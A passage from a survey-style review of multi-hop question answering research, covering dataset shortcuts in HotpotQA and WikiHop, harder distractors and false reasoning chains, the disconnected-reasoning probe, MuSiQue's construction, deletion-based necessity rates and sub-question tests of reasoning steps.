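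Chen and Durrett (2019), in *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, reached a similar result with even smaller pieces of text. Their model scored each sentence separately and picked the one most likely to contain the answer. It was right for 57.2% of HotpotQA questions and 66.1% of questions in WikiHop, the Wikipedia part of QAngaroo. Picking at random would have been right about 5–7% of the time.

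One HotpotQA question asks which city the Oberoi family's hotel company has its head office in. The reader should first learn that the family runs the Oberoi Group. However, the sentence about the group contains "Oberoi", "hotel company" and "head office" as well as the answer, Delhi, so matching words is enough. Finding the right sentence is easier than giving the answer, since a sentence may contain several candidates. Chen and Durrett acknowledge that this may make their figure for HotpotQA somewhat too high.

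Chen and Durrett also tested the effect of answer options. On WikiHop, which is multiple choice, a model that saw only the question and the options scored 59.70%, while the best of three published systems scored 64.80%. They also turned HotpotQA into a multiple-choice test by adding nine random entities from the paragraphs to each correct answer. The model that did not see the paragraphs scored 68.01%, and BiDAF++, an improved version of BiDAF that did, scored only 70.01%.

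BiDAF++ did better, at 76.01%, when Chen and Durrett trained it to mark answer spans and used the options only at test time. Training on the options had apparently taught it to match them to the question and rely less on the paragraphs. Random entities are easy to rule out, but adding more of them to the options didn't give models that saw the paragraphs a clear lead over models that didn't. Chen and Durrett therefore recommend span answers, and advise dataset makers to run a model that reads each sentence separately before calling a dataset multi-hop.

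### Choosing harder distractors

Weak distractors seem easy to fix because one can replace them without changing the questions. Min and colleagues retrieved 50 paragraphs for each question and kept as distractors the eight that single-paragraph BERT scored as most likely to contain the answer. In a second version, they first removed paragraphs whose subject differed in type from the subjects of the needed paragraphs, for example a place instead of a person.

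| Test distractors | Trained on original distractors | Trained on new distractors |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 67.08 | 59.12 |
| New | 46.84 | 60.10 |
| New, matched by type | 40.73 | 58.42 |

The new distractors lowered F1 by 20 points, but retraining the model on distractors chosen the same way recovered about two-thirds of the loss. The retrained model still read each paragraph separately, so it must have found other cues within single paragraphs rather than learned to combine facts across them.

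A dataset can therefore look repaired when it is only unfamiliar to the old model. The initial drop in that model's score is a particularly poor measure here because the distractors were selected using that same model. A fairer test is to retrain a single-paragraph model on the repaired data and see how much it can still answer. By that measure, the new distractors helped, but only by about 7 points.

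### Adding a paragraph with a false answer

Jiang and Bansal (2019), in *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts*, found that a reader could locate the answer to 26 of 50 bridge questions by matching words. They then wrote new distractors instead of searching for existing ones. Their method, AddDoc, adds paragraphs that match the same words but lead to a different answer.

One of their examples concerns the singer Sachin Warrier, who once worked as a software engineer at Tata Consultancy Services. The answer is Mumbai, where the company has its headquarters. No distractor mentions a headquarters, so a model can find Mumbai without knowing who employed Warrier. AddDoc removes this shortcut as follows:

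1. It copies the paragraph that contains the answer and replaces the answer with a similar word, turning Mumbai into Delhi.
2. It replaces the company's name with the title of a random article, in this case "Valencia Street Circuit". Without this step, the text would give Warrier's employer two headquarters.
3. It puts the new paragraph in place of one of the original distractors.
4. It also adds a genuine paragraph with the same title, so that a model can't spot the fake by a title that appears nowhere else.

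A reader who knows that Warrier worked for Tata can ignore the paragraph about Delhi. For each paragraph containing the answer, Jiang and Bansal added four distracting paragraphs like this one. They then tested a standard model and one designed to work in two steps. They also trained versions of both to identify the supporting facts. The table gives the exact-match scores.

| Model | Ordinary training, ordinary test | Ordinary training, altered test | Altered training, ordinary test | Altered training, altered test |
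|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 42.32 | 26.67 | 41.55 | 37.65 |
| Standard, with supporting facts | 43.12 | 34.00 | 45.12 | 44.65 |
| Two-step | 47.68 | 34.71 | 45.71 | 40.72 |
| Two-step, with supporting facts | 46.41 | 32.30 | 47.08 | 46.87 |

The standard model's score fell by almost 16 points on the altered test. When an ordinarily trained model switched from a right answer to a wrong one, the new answer included text from an added paragraph 96.3% of the time. The two-step model scored higher on the original test but still fell by 13 points, so its design helped less than its scores suggest. Training the standard model to identify the supporting facts reduced its drop to 9 points, but the same training didn't help the two-step model on this test.

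Adding altered examples to the training data brought the standard model's score back up to 37.65. This recovery is harder to interpret than the one Min and colleagues found, because these models received all the paragraphs together. They may have learned to check which company Warrier worked for, but they may also have learned to recognise fake paragraphs. Some fakes are odd enough to stand out, such as one about an Indian technology company named after a Spanish racing circuit. Adding genuine paragraphs with the same titles removes only one such clue. With eight added paragraphs instead of four, the retrained standard model's score fell to 34.14.

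Adding paragraphs cannot make some questions require more than one fact. For example, one question asks who produced the film that was Jennifer Kent's directorial debut, and a single paragraph names the film, its director and its producers. An added paragraph could make a second fact necessary only by contradicting that paragraph.

### False chains of reasoning

AddDoc no longer misleads large language models. In *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Bhuiya, Schlegel and Winkler (2024) tested it on Llama-2-13B, Llama-2-70B and Mixtral-8x7B, and none scored lower than on the original questions. They suspected the added paragraphs were too easy to dismiss because nothing connected them to the rest of the text, so they wrote pairs of paragraphs that form a complete but false chain of reasoning.

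One question asks how many people can sit in the arena where the Lewiston Maineiacs played their home games. Bhuiya and colleagues changed "home" to "playoff" and had GPT-4 write two paragraphs to match. The first says the team played its playoff games at an invented Maple Leaf Arena, and the second says that arena has 4,500 seats. The correct answer to the original question still comes from the paragraphs about the real arena, but a reader has to notice the word "home".

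For each question, two or four such paragraphs replaced existing distractors. The table gives F1 scores. Longformer, an older type of model trained on HotpotQA, is included for comparison. GPT-4 was tested on only 250 questions.

| Model | Original paragraphs | With false paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 45.8 | 33.8 |
| Llama-2-70B | 67.7 | 53.2 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 68.1 | 48.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 77.2 | 52.7 |
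| GPT-4, two false paragraphs | 87.1 | 79.9 |
| GPT-4, four false paragraphs | 91.1 | 77.0 |
| Longformer | 82.1 | 62.2 |

These errors don't necessarily mean that a model failed to combine facts. A model that answers "4,500" may have taken the number from the second false paragraph alone, but it may also have connected two facts by following the chain from the team to the Maple Leaf Arena, and overlooked one word in the question. Bhuiya and colleagues compared false paragraphs that formed a complete chain with false paragraphs that were unconnected. The complete chains hurt the performance of both Llama models and Mixtral more, which suggests that these models did follow connections between paragraphs. GPT-3.5 did slightly worse with the unconnected paragraphs.

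Bhuiya and colleagues' conclusion that people easily dismiss the false chains is also uncertain. Five people answered 49 of the altered multiple-choice questions using only the relevant sentences, and averaged 70.6%. For 95.9% of the questions, at least one of the five answered correctly, so nearly all the questions were answerable. But nobody tested these people without the false paragraphs, so their errors may have had other causes.

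Later work confirms that distractors do more harm when they resemble the question. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) found that reasoning models became less accurate as the similarity increased. They also reasoned for longer, apparently because they treated the distractors as useful information. *The First Drop of Ink* (2026) varied the proportion of hard distractors on HotpotQA and three other datasets, and found that the first 10% tended to cause a disproportionate share of the total drop in performance.

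*CRiT-QA* (Yun, Kwon and Kim, 2026) combined false chains with invented facts, so that a model could not answer from memory. The dataset was built from MuSiQue, which forms each question from connected single-step questions, by replacing the answer to every step with a fictional name and adding one false chain that branches off at each step. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an exact match score of 59.08 when given only the original supporting paragraphs. Its score fell to 50.86 with invented facts, and to 47.74 when the false chains were also added.

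The false chains thus lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by only 3 points, while the invented facts lowered it by 8. The model may have answered the original questions partly from memory, or it may have had trouble using text that contradicted its training data. A language model wrote the new passages, and any flaws in them would also have lowered the score. Most of the ten models did worse as the number of steps increased, but questions with more steps also had more false chains, so these results don't separate the two effects.

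### Removing a fact from the text

Another way to find out whether a model needs a fact is to delete it and ask again. Tao, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *REALHOP*, did this with DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max. They took the questions that a model answered correctly with the full text, deleted the evidence for one step at a time, and counted how often the answer became wrong. They call the result the behavioural necessity rate:

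rate = average over correctly answered questions of (deletions that make the answer wrong / deletions tested)

For example, if a model answers 100 two-step questions correctly, there are 200 deletions to test. If 34 of them lead to a wrong answer, the rate is 17%. As a control, Tao and colleagues deleted similar amounts of irrelevant text, which had little effect on most datasets. The table gives averages for the three models.

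| Dataset | Accuracy, full text | Accuracy, one step deleted | Necessity rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 81.2% | 69.7% | 16.6% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 88.6% | 74.5% | 17.0% |
| MuSiQue | 87.4% | 65.4% | 27.4% |
| HotpotQA with Bhuiya and colleagues' false chains | 87.8% | 44.8% | 48.9% |

The rate for HotpotQA is too low for weak distractors to explain it. In a typical bridge question, one of the two deletions removes the supporting sentence that states the answer. A model that depended on that sentence would fail at least that half of the tests, even if it could guess the bridge entity. The models probably knew many of the answers already, though some answers may also have appeared elsewhere in the text. *GRASP* (2026) likewise reports that Gemini, given no paragraphs, scored surprisingly well on HotpotQA but much worse on MuSiQue.

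The last row also shows that models have improved since 2024. With the full text, the three models answered 87.8% of the questions correctly despite the false chains, which misled them mainly when part of the real evidence was missing. The false chains therefore raise the necessity rate partly by giving the models a wrong answer to choose when evidence is missing, and not only by making them use the real evidence more.

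Tao and colleagues then rebuilt 790 MuSiQue questions to make every step necessary. They replaced the entities with invented ones, split some facts into two statements that a reader has to combine, and added complete chains of facts leading to wrong answers. In one example, a man's son and nephew each wrote a manuscript, and the two manuscripts are on display in different museums. To answer a question about the son's manuscript, a reader has to use the family relationship to choose the right museum.

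The average necessity rate rose from 27.4% to 94.4%, while the three models still answered 68.5–83.5% of the rebuilt questions correctly. On a smaller set of 73 questions, Tao and colleagues separated the effects of the changes:

| Version | Necessity rate, current models | Accuracy, current models | Accuracy, six earlier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 23.3% | 94.9% | 65.5% |
| Invented entities and rewritten facts | 57.9% | 93.0% | 58.8% |
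| Competing paths added | 91.3% | 82.8% | 19.5% |

The first change more than doubled the necessity rate but barely lowered the current models' accuracy. These models often hadn't needed the text to answer the original questions, but they could use it when they couldn't answer from memory. The earlier models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, had much more trouble with the competing paths. About two-thirds of the current models' wrong answers to the 790 rebuilt questions were the exact end point of a competing path.

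Unlike a correct answer on HotpotQA, a high necessity rate is good evidence that a model needed each piece of text. But as Tao and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't show what happens inside the model. The model might still reach an answer by eliminating alternatives instead of following the intended steps.

Long documents make the task even harder. Tao and colleagues placed similar chains of invented facts in texts of roughly 11,000 to 575,000 tokens and tested 16 models on 216 questions. Claude Opus 5 answered 82.6% correctly and GPT-5.6 Sol 64.5%, while the other 14 models scored between 26.1% and 54.5%. All 16 scored between 58.3% and 72.2% on the multiple-choice questions from LongBench v2 that served as a starting point. On a multiple-choice version of the new questions, the highest and lowest scores were still 59 points apart, so the difference in format doesn't explain the wider gap.

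## How much of a multi-hop score comes without connecting the facts?

Min and colleagues' single-paragraph BERT did well on HotpotQA, but its success didn't show how ordinary models, which receive all the paragraphs together, get their scores. Trivedi and colleagues therefore measured how much of its score an ordinary model could reach without connecting the facts, and whether newer models had become better at connecting them.

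### Disconnected reasoning

One of their examples asks which country gained independence when the Cold War started. The two supporting facts are that the Cold War started in 1947 and that India gained independence in 1947. A reader is meant to connect them through the year. However, India is the only country in the text with a date of independence, so a model can answer "India" without using the fact about the Cold War.

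The same model can also identify both supporting facts by searching separately for a sentence about a country's independence and one about the Cold War, since the text has only one of each. Trivedi and colleagues call this disconnected reasoning, because the model never uses one supporting fact to select or interpret another. Their minimum requirement for multi-hop reasoning is that at least one fact influences how the model selects or uses the others. They do not try to define good multi-hop reasoning, which they consider partly subjective.

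Their test for it is the DiRe condition (short for "disconnected reasoning"). For a question with two supporting facts, it works like this:

1. Hide the first fact, leave the rest of the text in place and ask the question. Record the answer and the model's confidence in it.
2. Restore the first fact, hide the second and ask again.
3. Keep whichever answer has the higher confidence.

If that answer is correct, the model meets the condition, because it produced the answer without being given the two facts together. The table shows invented answers and confidence scores for two imaginary models.

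| Hidden fact | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the Cold War | India (0.8) | India (0.2) |
| India's independence | Germany (0.3) | Germany (0.4) |
| **Answer kept** | India, correct | Germany, wrong |

Model A meets the condition because it assigns high confidence to India even without the date of the Cold War. Model B also predicts India, but with less confidence than it assigns to the wrong answer. When the task is to identify the supporting facts, the tester instead combines the facts the model marked in the two rounds and checks whether they make up the full set.

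### Turning the condition into a score

A question's n supporting facts can be divided into two groups in 2^(n−1) − 1 ways, which gives one split for two facts, three for three facts and seven for four. The tester has to try every split. In a three-fact question, for example, a model might properly connect the first two facts but find the third without using them. Only the split that keeps the first two together is sure to reveal this.

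The probe score for a question q is the model's best result over all the splits:

probe(q) = max over splits of F1(more confident answer)

The part of a model's score that it could have reached by disconnected reasoning is then

disconnected score = average over questions of min(ordinary F1, probe(q))

If a model scores 1.0 on a question with the full text and 0.6 on the probe, 0.6 counts as disconnected. If it scores 0 with the full text, nothing counts as disconnected, even if it answers correctly when a fact is hidden. Taking the maximum makes the probe harsher on questions with more facts, because a model has seven chances to be right by luck on a four-fact question and only one on a two-fact question. This does not affect the results for HotpotQA, where each question has two supporting paragraphs.

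### Results on HotpotQA

Trivedi and colleagues compared XLNet with a much simpler recurrent network, based on the one Yang and colleagues had published with HotpotQA. XLNet had an answer F1 of 71.9. It could have reached 54.4 by disconnected reasoning, which leaves 17.5 points for connecting facts. The simpler model had an F1 of 60.2, with about the same number of points left for connecting facts. Nearly all of XLNet's 12-point lead therefore came from the part of the score that doesn't require connecting facts. On a joint score for the answer and the supporting paragraphs, XLNet was 14 points ahead, but its part left for connecting facts was only 3 points larger.

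XLNet had not seen texts with a missing paragraph in training, which might have affected its answers. But briefly fine-tuning it on a small share of the probe's examples changed the results little.

As a further check, they trained a version of XLNet that reads one paragraph at a time and so can't connect facts in different paragraphs. It reached an F1 of 67.4 on HotpotQA and almost the same on the probe, as expected if the probe works. This confirms that the probe detects a model that can't connect facts, but it doesn't show whether the probe would wrongly flag a model that does connect them.

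The figure of 17.5 is therefore less exact than it looks. A model that answers "India" with the Cold War sentence hidden may still use that sentence when it is present, just as Srikanth and Rudinger's inference model used premises it often did not need. The probe would then understate how much the model connects facts. It could also overstate this if hiding a paragraph disrupts the model for some other reason. The comparison between the two models is more reliable because the probe was the same for both.

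*Counterfactual Multihop QA* (Guo, Gong and Lai, 2022) later ran the probe on four models, including BERT and XLNet. Their answer F1 was 71.7 to 76.2 on HotpotQA and 44.5 to 50.3 on the probe. Guo and colleagues also tried a training method intended to reduce disconnected reasoning. It lowered the probe's answer score by 0.5 to 5.9 points in three of the models but raised it by 3.8 points in DFGN.

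Trivedi and colleagues also trained XLNet on the probe's reduced texts to find out how much disconnected reasoning the dataset permits. The model reached an F1 of 59.8 for answers and 91.2 for identifying the supporting paragraphs. Asking a model to mark its evidence therefore does not prevent disconnected reasoning, because the model can find each piece of evidence separately.

### Recognising that a fact is missing

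A model that handles facts separately can give the same answer when one of them is missing. In the Cold War example, the text also mentions another war, which began in 1950. If the sentence about the Cold War is removed, such a model will still answer "India" and mark the sentence about the other war as its second supporting fact. A model that connects the facts would detect that 1950 doesn't match 1947.

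Trivedi and colleagues used this difference to make a harder version of HotpotQA. The model receives each question with three versions of the text and has to decide whether each version contains enough information:

| Removed from the text | Correct label |
|---|---|
| First supporting paragraph | Insufficient |
| Second supporting paragraph | Insufficient |
| One irrelevant paragraph | Sufficient |

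Removing an irrelevant paragraph from the third version keeps the number of paragraphs equal, so a model cannot infer the label from length. The model gets credit for its answer to the third version only if it labels all three versions correctly, so a model that always chooses the same label scores zero.

With this sufficiency transformation, the answer score that XLNet could reach by disconnected reasoning fell from 59.8 to 40.7. The transformation also worked better than the paragraphs with false answers that Jiang and Bansal had added. On a joint score for answers and supporting sentences, disconnected reasoning reached 47 with the added paragraphs, 36 with the transformation and 33 with both.

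Ordinary scores fell too, and part of that drop may be unrelated to reasoning. For example, scores could fall because a model must get three decisions right instead of one. To test this, Trivedi and colleagues gave XLNet three copies of each text, each with one irrelevant paragraph removed, and required a correct answer on all three. Its exact-match score barely changed.

Wrong labels are another possible cause of the drop. One question asks which genre Dusty Drake and Joe Diffie both sing. If the paragraph on Diffie is missing, a reader can still learn from a paragraph about one of his songs that he is a country artist, so the label "insufficient" is wrong. Crowdworkers checked one irrelevant paragraph for each of 115 questions and found such a substitute for 2 of them. From this, Trivedi and colleagues estimate that wrong labels would lower a person's exact match by about 6%. They observed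 a drop of about 18%, so wrong labels may explain some of it, but probably not most.

### Facts the model already knows

The probe is unfair to a model that has already learned one of the supporting facts, as Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a model has learned that the Cold War began in 1947. With the Cold War sentence hidden, it can still read that India gained independence in 1947, connect the two facts and answer correctly. The probe counts this answer as disconnected even though the model took the intended steps.

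They expect their transformation to reduce the problem, because a model that connects facts can better notice what is missing from the text. But this works only if the model judges the text without relying on what it remembers.

The problem is much larger for current language models because they have learned so many of the facts in these datasets. *Hi-Q* (2026), a paper on searching for evidence, tested models on the questions alone. GPT-4o-mini had an F1 of 39.7 on HotpotQA and 21.7 on MuSiQue, and the stronger GPT-5 reached 37.6 on MuSiQue. When GPT-5 wrote search queries for these questions, it also often named intermediate people or places that no search had returned.

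If someone ran the probe on such a model, a high disconnected score could mean that the model skipped a step or that it supplied a missing fact from memory. Asking the question without any text only partly distinguishes these explanations. A model may know when the Cold War began but not when India gained independence. It would then fail without the text but still benefit from its memory on the probe.

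The invented entities that Tao and colleagues used avoid much of this problem. For a two-fact question, their deletion test uses the same reduced texts as the probe but scores them differently. A model that reads only the paragraph with the answer would have a necessity rate of 50% on two-fact questions and 25% on four-fact questions, even though the probe could count its entire score as disconnected. The average necessity rate of 27.4% on MuSiQue is therefore not evidence that the models connected the facts. A model that reads only the answer paragraph could not, however, reach the 94.4% found on the rebuilt questions.

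### How MuSiQue filters out shortcuts

The sufficiency transformation makes existing questions harder to answer by a shortcut. *MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) instead built a new dataset in which each step was supposed to depend on the one before it.

They explain the aim with a simple calculation. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and the steps are independent, it completes k steps with probability p^k. If it skips to the last step and guesses, it succeeds with some probability r, which does not fall as the question gets longer. For example, if p = 0.8 and r = 0.5, the model completes all the steps 64% of the time for two steps, 51% for three and 41% for four, so the shortcut succeeds more often on four-step questions. To reward models for taking every step, a dataset has to keep r below p^k.

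The construction has seven main stages:

1. Collect single-step questions from five existing datasets, including SQuAD and Natural Questions.
2. Find pairs in which the answer to one question appears in the other. "Who was the first President of Namibia?" has the answer Sam Nujoma, and another question is "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?"
3. Discard pairs that allow a shortcut. Trained models try to answer the first question without its passage, and the second with the name "Sam Nujoma" removed. If they do too well on either, the pair goes.
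4. Link the remaining pairs into questions of two, three or four steps.
5. Divide the questions so that the training set shares no single-step question, answer or supporting paragraph with the test set.
6. Add distractors to bring each text to 20 paragraphs. These come from paragraphs that support other single-step questions, so they look like evidence.
7. Have crowdworkers turn each chain into one question, such as "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?"

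The filter in the third stage kept 74.5% of the first questions but only 26.5% of the second ones. So the models could usually answer the second question without the name that was supposed to link it to the first. Trivedi and colleagues later repeated the test on the finished dataset with newly trained models, and 79.0% of the second questions passed. About a fifth still allowed a shortcut, far fewer than before.

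The finished dataset has 24,814 questions. The table compares answer F1 on this dataset, HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, with about 20,000 training questions for each.

| Test | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 84.5 | 83.2 | 78.0 |
| Model that reads one paragraph | 64.8 | 60.1 | 32.0 |
| Model without the question | 18.4 | 50.1 | 3.4 |
| Model without the paragraphs | 19.6 | 27.0 | 4.6 |
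| Disconnected reasoning (probe) | 68.8 | 63.4 | 37.8 |

Models could score far fewer points on MuSiQue than on 2WikiMultiHopQA without connecting facts, but they also scored lower on it overall. The type of model used for the probe had an ordinary F1 of 79.5 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 47.3 on MuSiQue, and its probe score was about 80% of the ordinary score on each. The 80% figure is probably too high for MuSiQue, because its three- and four-step questions give a model more splits on which to succeed. Even so, this type of model could apparently have earned most of its MuSiQue score without connecting the facts.

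A model that answered the steps one at a time had an F1 of 57.9 on two-step questions and 28.1 on four-step questions. A Longformer that read the whole text at once had an F1 of around 42 regardless of the number of steps, as one would expect if it went straight to the last step.

Trivedi and colleagues also measured the effect of leaving out parts of the construction. In the table, the Longformer received the complete example, while the other two models received only part of it.

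| Version of MuSiQue | One paragraph | No question | Longformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished dataset | 32.0 | 3.4 | 42.3 |
| Without the shortcut filter | 59.2 | 8.6 | 60.6 |
| Random division into training and test | 85.1 | 69.5 | 87.3 |

Without the filter, a model that read one paragraph did almost as well as one that read them all. The comparison isn't exact, because the questions for this version were written by a program rather than by crowdworkers. Splitting the questions randomly between training and test sets had an even larger effect. A model could then score 69.5 without seeing the question, presumably because it recognised paragraphs and answers from training.

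Scores also rose when the distractors came from all of Wikipedia. The one-paragraph model scored 41.7 instead of 32.0, and the model that wasn't given the question identified the supporting paragraphs with an F1 of 66.4 instead of 0. Paragraphs that had once served as evidence must have looked different from ordinary ones.

A second version, MuSiQue-Full, also pairs every question with a text that lacks the answer to one of the steps. As in the sufficiency transformation, a model gets no credit unless it correctly identifies which text is sufficient. The one-paragraph model's score on the test set fell from 35.7 to 2.3, while the best complete model still scored 34.8.

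### Current scores on MuSiQue

Language models have since closed most or all of the gap to people. Sánchez, Dehnad and Siero (2026), in *Toryx Stratum*, tested eleven models on 300 MuSiQue questions in October 2026 and also ran the best five on HotpotQA. They gave the models about 45 passages per MuSiQue question, more than twice the usual number.

| Model | MuSiQue, exact match | MuSiQue, F1 | HotpotQA, F1 |
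|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 67.0 | 77.4 | 82.6 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 66.7 | 78.6 | 81.9 |
| Grok 4.6 | 62.3 | 78.0 | 79.1 |
| GPT-6.1 | 59.3 | 75.5 | 78.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58.0 | 74.5 | 80.1 |

The models now do about as well as crowdworkers, who had reached an F1 of 78.0 on a sample of 125 MuSiQue questions. The difference between the two datasets has also shrunk to between 1 and 6 points. The other six models had exact-match scores between 31.3 and 49.7. The study comes from a company that was also testing its own product, but the product finished behind all five of these models on MuSiQue.

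A high score on MuSiQue is weaker evidence that a model connects facts than it was in 2021. GPT-5 scored an F1 of 37.6 without any passages, almost the same as the 37.8 that the older model reached by disconnected reasoning with the passages. The two scores come from different samples of questions, but memory alone now earns about as many points as the shortcuts that MuSiQue was designed to remove.

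Distractors still make the dataset harder, at least for smaller models. Sánchez and colleagues tested a 30-billion-parameter model on 200 other MuSiQue questions. Its exact-match score was 68.0 when it was given only the supporting passages and 52.5 when it was given all 45 or so. So some of the difficulty is in finding the facts, not connecting them.

Some questions are also faulty, which limits how high any score can go. From a sample of 80 questions, Tao and colleagues examined those that at most two of nine models had answered correctly, and found seven in which the question or the reference answer was defective. One asks which county borders Bancroft's county, although several do. Another has 1981 as its only accepted answer, so models that answered "early 1980s" lost credit.

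The probe and the deletion test both depend on the marking of supporting facts, which isn't fully reliable either. If a marked paragraph doesn't contain the needed fact, hiding it doesn't show whether the model used that fact. Mo, Mo and Zhu (2026), in *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering*, had GPT-4.1-mini judge whether the passages found by a search system could answer each step of the MuSiQue questions. In 27.3% of the steps, the system had found the marked passage but the judge couldn't find the fact. By a stricter count, the share was about 9%. The judge agreed with people in 92% of 200 cases, but when they disagreed, it had usually missed a fact that people could find, so the true share is probably somewhat lower.

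Researchers also use MuSiQue's single-step questions for training. In *Compositional Self-Improvement*, Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3.5 models answer the steps in order, then trained them to give the final answer directly. In the first round, only 45% of the smallest model's final answers and 65% of the largest model's were correct, but training on them improved all three model sizes. Training on the models' direct answers to the complete questions helped little. The trained models answered without writing out the steps, so their higher scores don't show whether they still worked through the steps.

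## Can the steps between question and answer be checked?

Besides changing or removing text to see what happens to the answer, as in the tests described so far, researchers can ask a model about the steps themselves. If a question requires identifying a film and then finding a date connected with it, a model that gives the right date but names the wrong film probably found the date some other way. The tests of reasoning steps that Ho and colleagues review are based on this idea.

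A model's answers to sub-questions are evidence, but not proof, of how it answered the full question. A model may take a step while answering the full question but fail a sub-question about that step because the wording or the expected form of the answer is unfamiliar. It may also answer every sub-question correctly without using those steps for the full question.

### Sub-questions of HotpotQA

Tang, Ng and Tung (2020) tested whether multi-hop models can answer the single-step questions that make up a multi-hop question. They used 1,000 bridge questions from HotpotQA. A program split each question in two and took the bridge entity as the answer to the first part. Annotators then corrected the results and discarded questions that did not need both steps.

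A model was asked what year Guns N' Roses did a promo for a film with Arnold Schwarzenegger as a former New York detective. It correctly answered 1999, the year given in a paragraph about one of the band's songs. But when asked for the film, which is *End of Days*, it named *True Lies*, another Schwarzenegger film that appears in a distractor. It may have found the year just by matching the band's name.

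Tang and colleagues tested three leading models of the time, DFGN, DecompRC and CogQA. When a model answered the full question correctly, it missed at least one sub-question in 49.8–60.4% of cases. These figures are based on exact match, which counts harmless differences as errors, such as "1986 to 2013" for "from 1986 to 2013". They therefore also tried a looser rule, which accepts an answer if its F1 is above 0.8, or above 0.6 when one answer contains the other, and the share fell to 38–49%. The table uses the looser rule to divide up the correct answers.

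| Sub-questions missed | DFGN | DecompRC | CogQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 62% | 61% |
| First only | 23% | 22% | 25% |
| Second only | 17% | 11% | 9% |
| Both | 9% | 5% | 5% |

Only the "first only" row fits a model that skips the first step and goes straight to the last fact. The second sub-question names the film and has the same answer as the full question, so such a model should answer it at least as easily as the full question. A model that gets it wrong is more likely to be sensitive to wording. The clearest evidence of a skipped step therefore comes from 22–25% of the correct answers, at most half the headline figure.

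Even these cases are not conclusive. The full question about the film mentions Guns N' Roses, and the paragraph about the band's song names *End of Days*. The first sub-question leaves out the band, a clue that a model could have used to identify the film. But unfamiliar wording is unlikely to explain all the failures. DecompRC answers questions by splitting them into parts, and Tang and colleagues used its splitting method to draft the sub-questions. It still missed the first sub-question about as often as the other models did.

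### Finding, comparing and subtracting dates

Researchers can check whether the form of a sub-question is the problem by training the model on that form and testing it again. Ho, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022) did this in *How Well Do Multi-hop Reading Comprehension Models Understand Date Information?* Their dataset, HieraDate, has 549 test questions about who was born first, died first or lived longer, each with the two paragraphs that contain the dates. In separate questions, the model must find the dates, compare or subtract them, and answer the opposite of the main question, such as who was born later.

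The two models tested were HGN, a model for HotpotQA, and NumNet+, the DROP model that represents each number separately. Only HGN can answer yes/no questions, and only NumNet+ can calculate. The table gives F1 scores, except for date comparisons, where it gives exact match.

| Task | HGN, untrained on HieraDate | HGN, trained | NumNet+, untrained on HieraDate | NumNet+, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
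| Main question | 76.2 | 82.7 | 71.6 | 95.2 |
| Find a date | 96.1 | 97.1 | 47.9 | 97.7 |
| Compare two dates | 53.1 | 100 | – | – |
| Subtract full dates | – | – | 22.8 | 36.0 |
| Subtract years | – | – | 83.1 | 94.4 |
| Opposite question | 81.6 | 78.6 | 71.9 | 94.9 |

Before HGN was trained on questions that compare dates, its score on them was close to the 50% expected from guessing. In one error, a model correctly chose which of two people died first, but answered "yes" both when asked whether 12 May 1990 came before 12 July 1637 and when asked whether it came after. After training, HGN made no mistakes on such questions. Ho and colleagues suspect that it had done badly only because it had never seen questions in this form. That is plausible, but training may also have taught HGN to compare dates, so we can't tell from its later success how it had answered the main questions before.

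The NumNet+ results show even more clearly how the form of an answer can affect its score. Before training, the model matched the expected date exactly in only 1.3% of cases, but its F1 was 47.9, so it was often returning part of the right date. A tester who looked only at exact match would have concluded that it could hardly find dates.

Training did not help much with subtracting full dates. NumNet+ was good at calculating a person's age at death from the years alone but not from complete dates, and Ho and colleagues conclude that it can subtract numbers but not dates. It may also have had trouble expressing the result. A difference between full dates has years, months and days, while NumNet+ was designed to calculate single numbers.

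A model that fails at this step hasn't necessarily used a shortcut on the main question. One question asks whether Andrzej Markowski (1924–1986) or François Missoffe (1919–2003) lived longer. Subtracting the years gives 62 and 84. Missoffe was actually 83 when he died, but he still lived longer. Subtracting the years is a rougher version of the intended step, and it gives the wrong answer only when the two lifespans are nearly equal.

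On questions about who was born or died first, the trained HGN model found the dates with an F1 of 98.0 and compared them perfectly, but its F1 on the main questions was only 85.7. It could do each step when asked, but evidently did not always combine them to answer the main question. Correct sub-answers are therefore weak evidence that a model uses the same steps when asked only the main question.

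### Ways of writing down the steps

To check a model's steps, researchers need a record of the intended ones. HotpotQA marks the sentences that support each answer, but a sentence often contains more than the fact a reader needs. *R4C* (Inoue, Stenetorp and Inui, 2019) gives the example of a sentence that calls *Return to Olympus* an album by the rock band Malfunkshun. The question requires only the fact that Malfunkshun is a rock band, so a model could mark the right sentence without identifying the right fact.

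Other datasets break the steps down further. A triple records one fact as a subject, a relation and an object. A sub-question asks for one fact or one operation. HieraDate's makers turned triples into sub-questions, so the same question can appear in both forms. This one asks whether George Washington or Lawrence Washington was born first:

| Step | As a triple | As a sub-question |
|---|---|---|
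| Find the first date | (George Washington, date of birth, February 22, 1732) | What is the birth date of George Washington? |
| Find the second date | (Lawrence Washington, date of birth, 1718) | When was Lawrence Washington born? |
| Compare them | – | Does February 22, 1732 come before 1718? |

The triples give the two dates but leave out the comparison, so a model could produce both triples and still choose the wrong man. Triples are more complete for a bridge question, where each fact leads to the next. *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* (Ho, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020), which introduced 2WikiMultiHopQA, gives the example of a question about the paternal grandfather of the 7th Earl of Exeter. One triple gives the earl's father, and the other gives that man's father.

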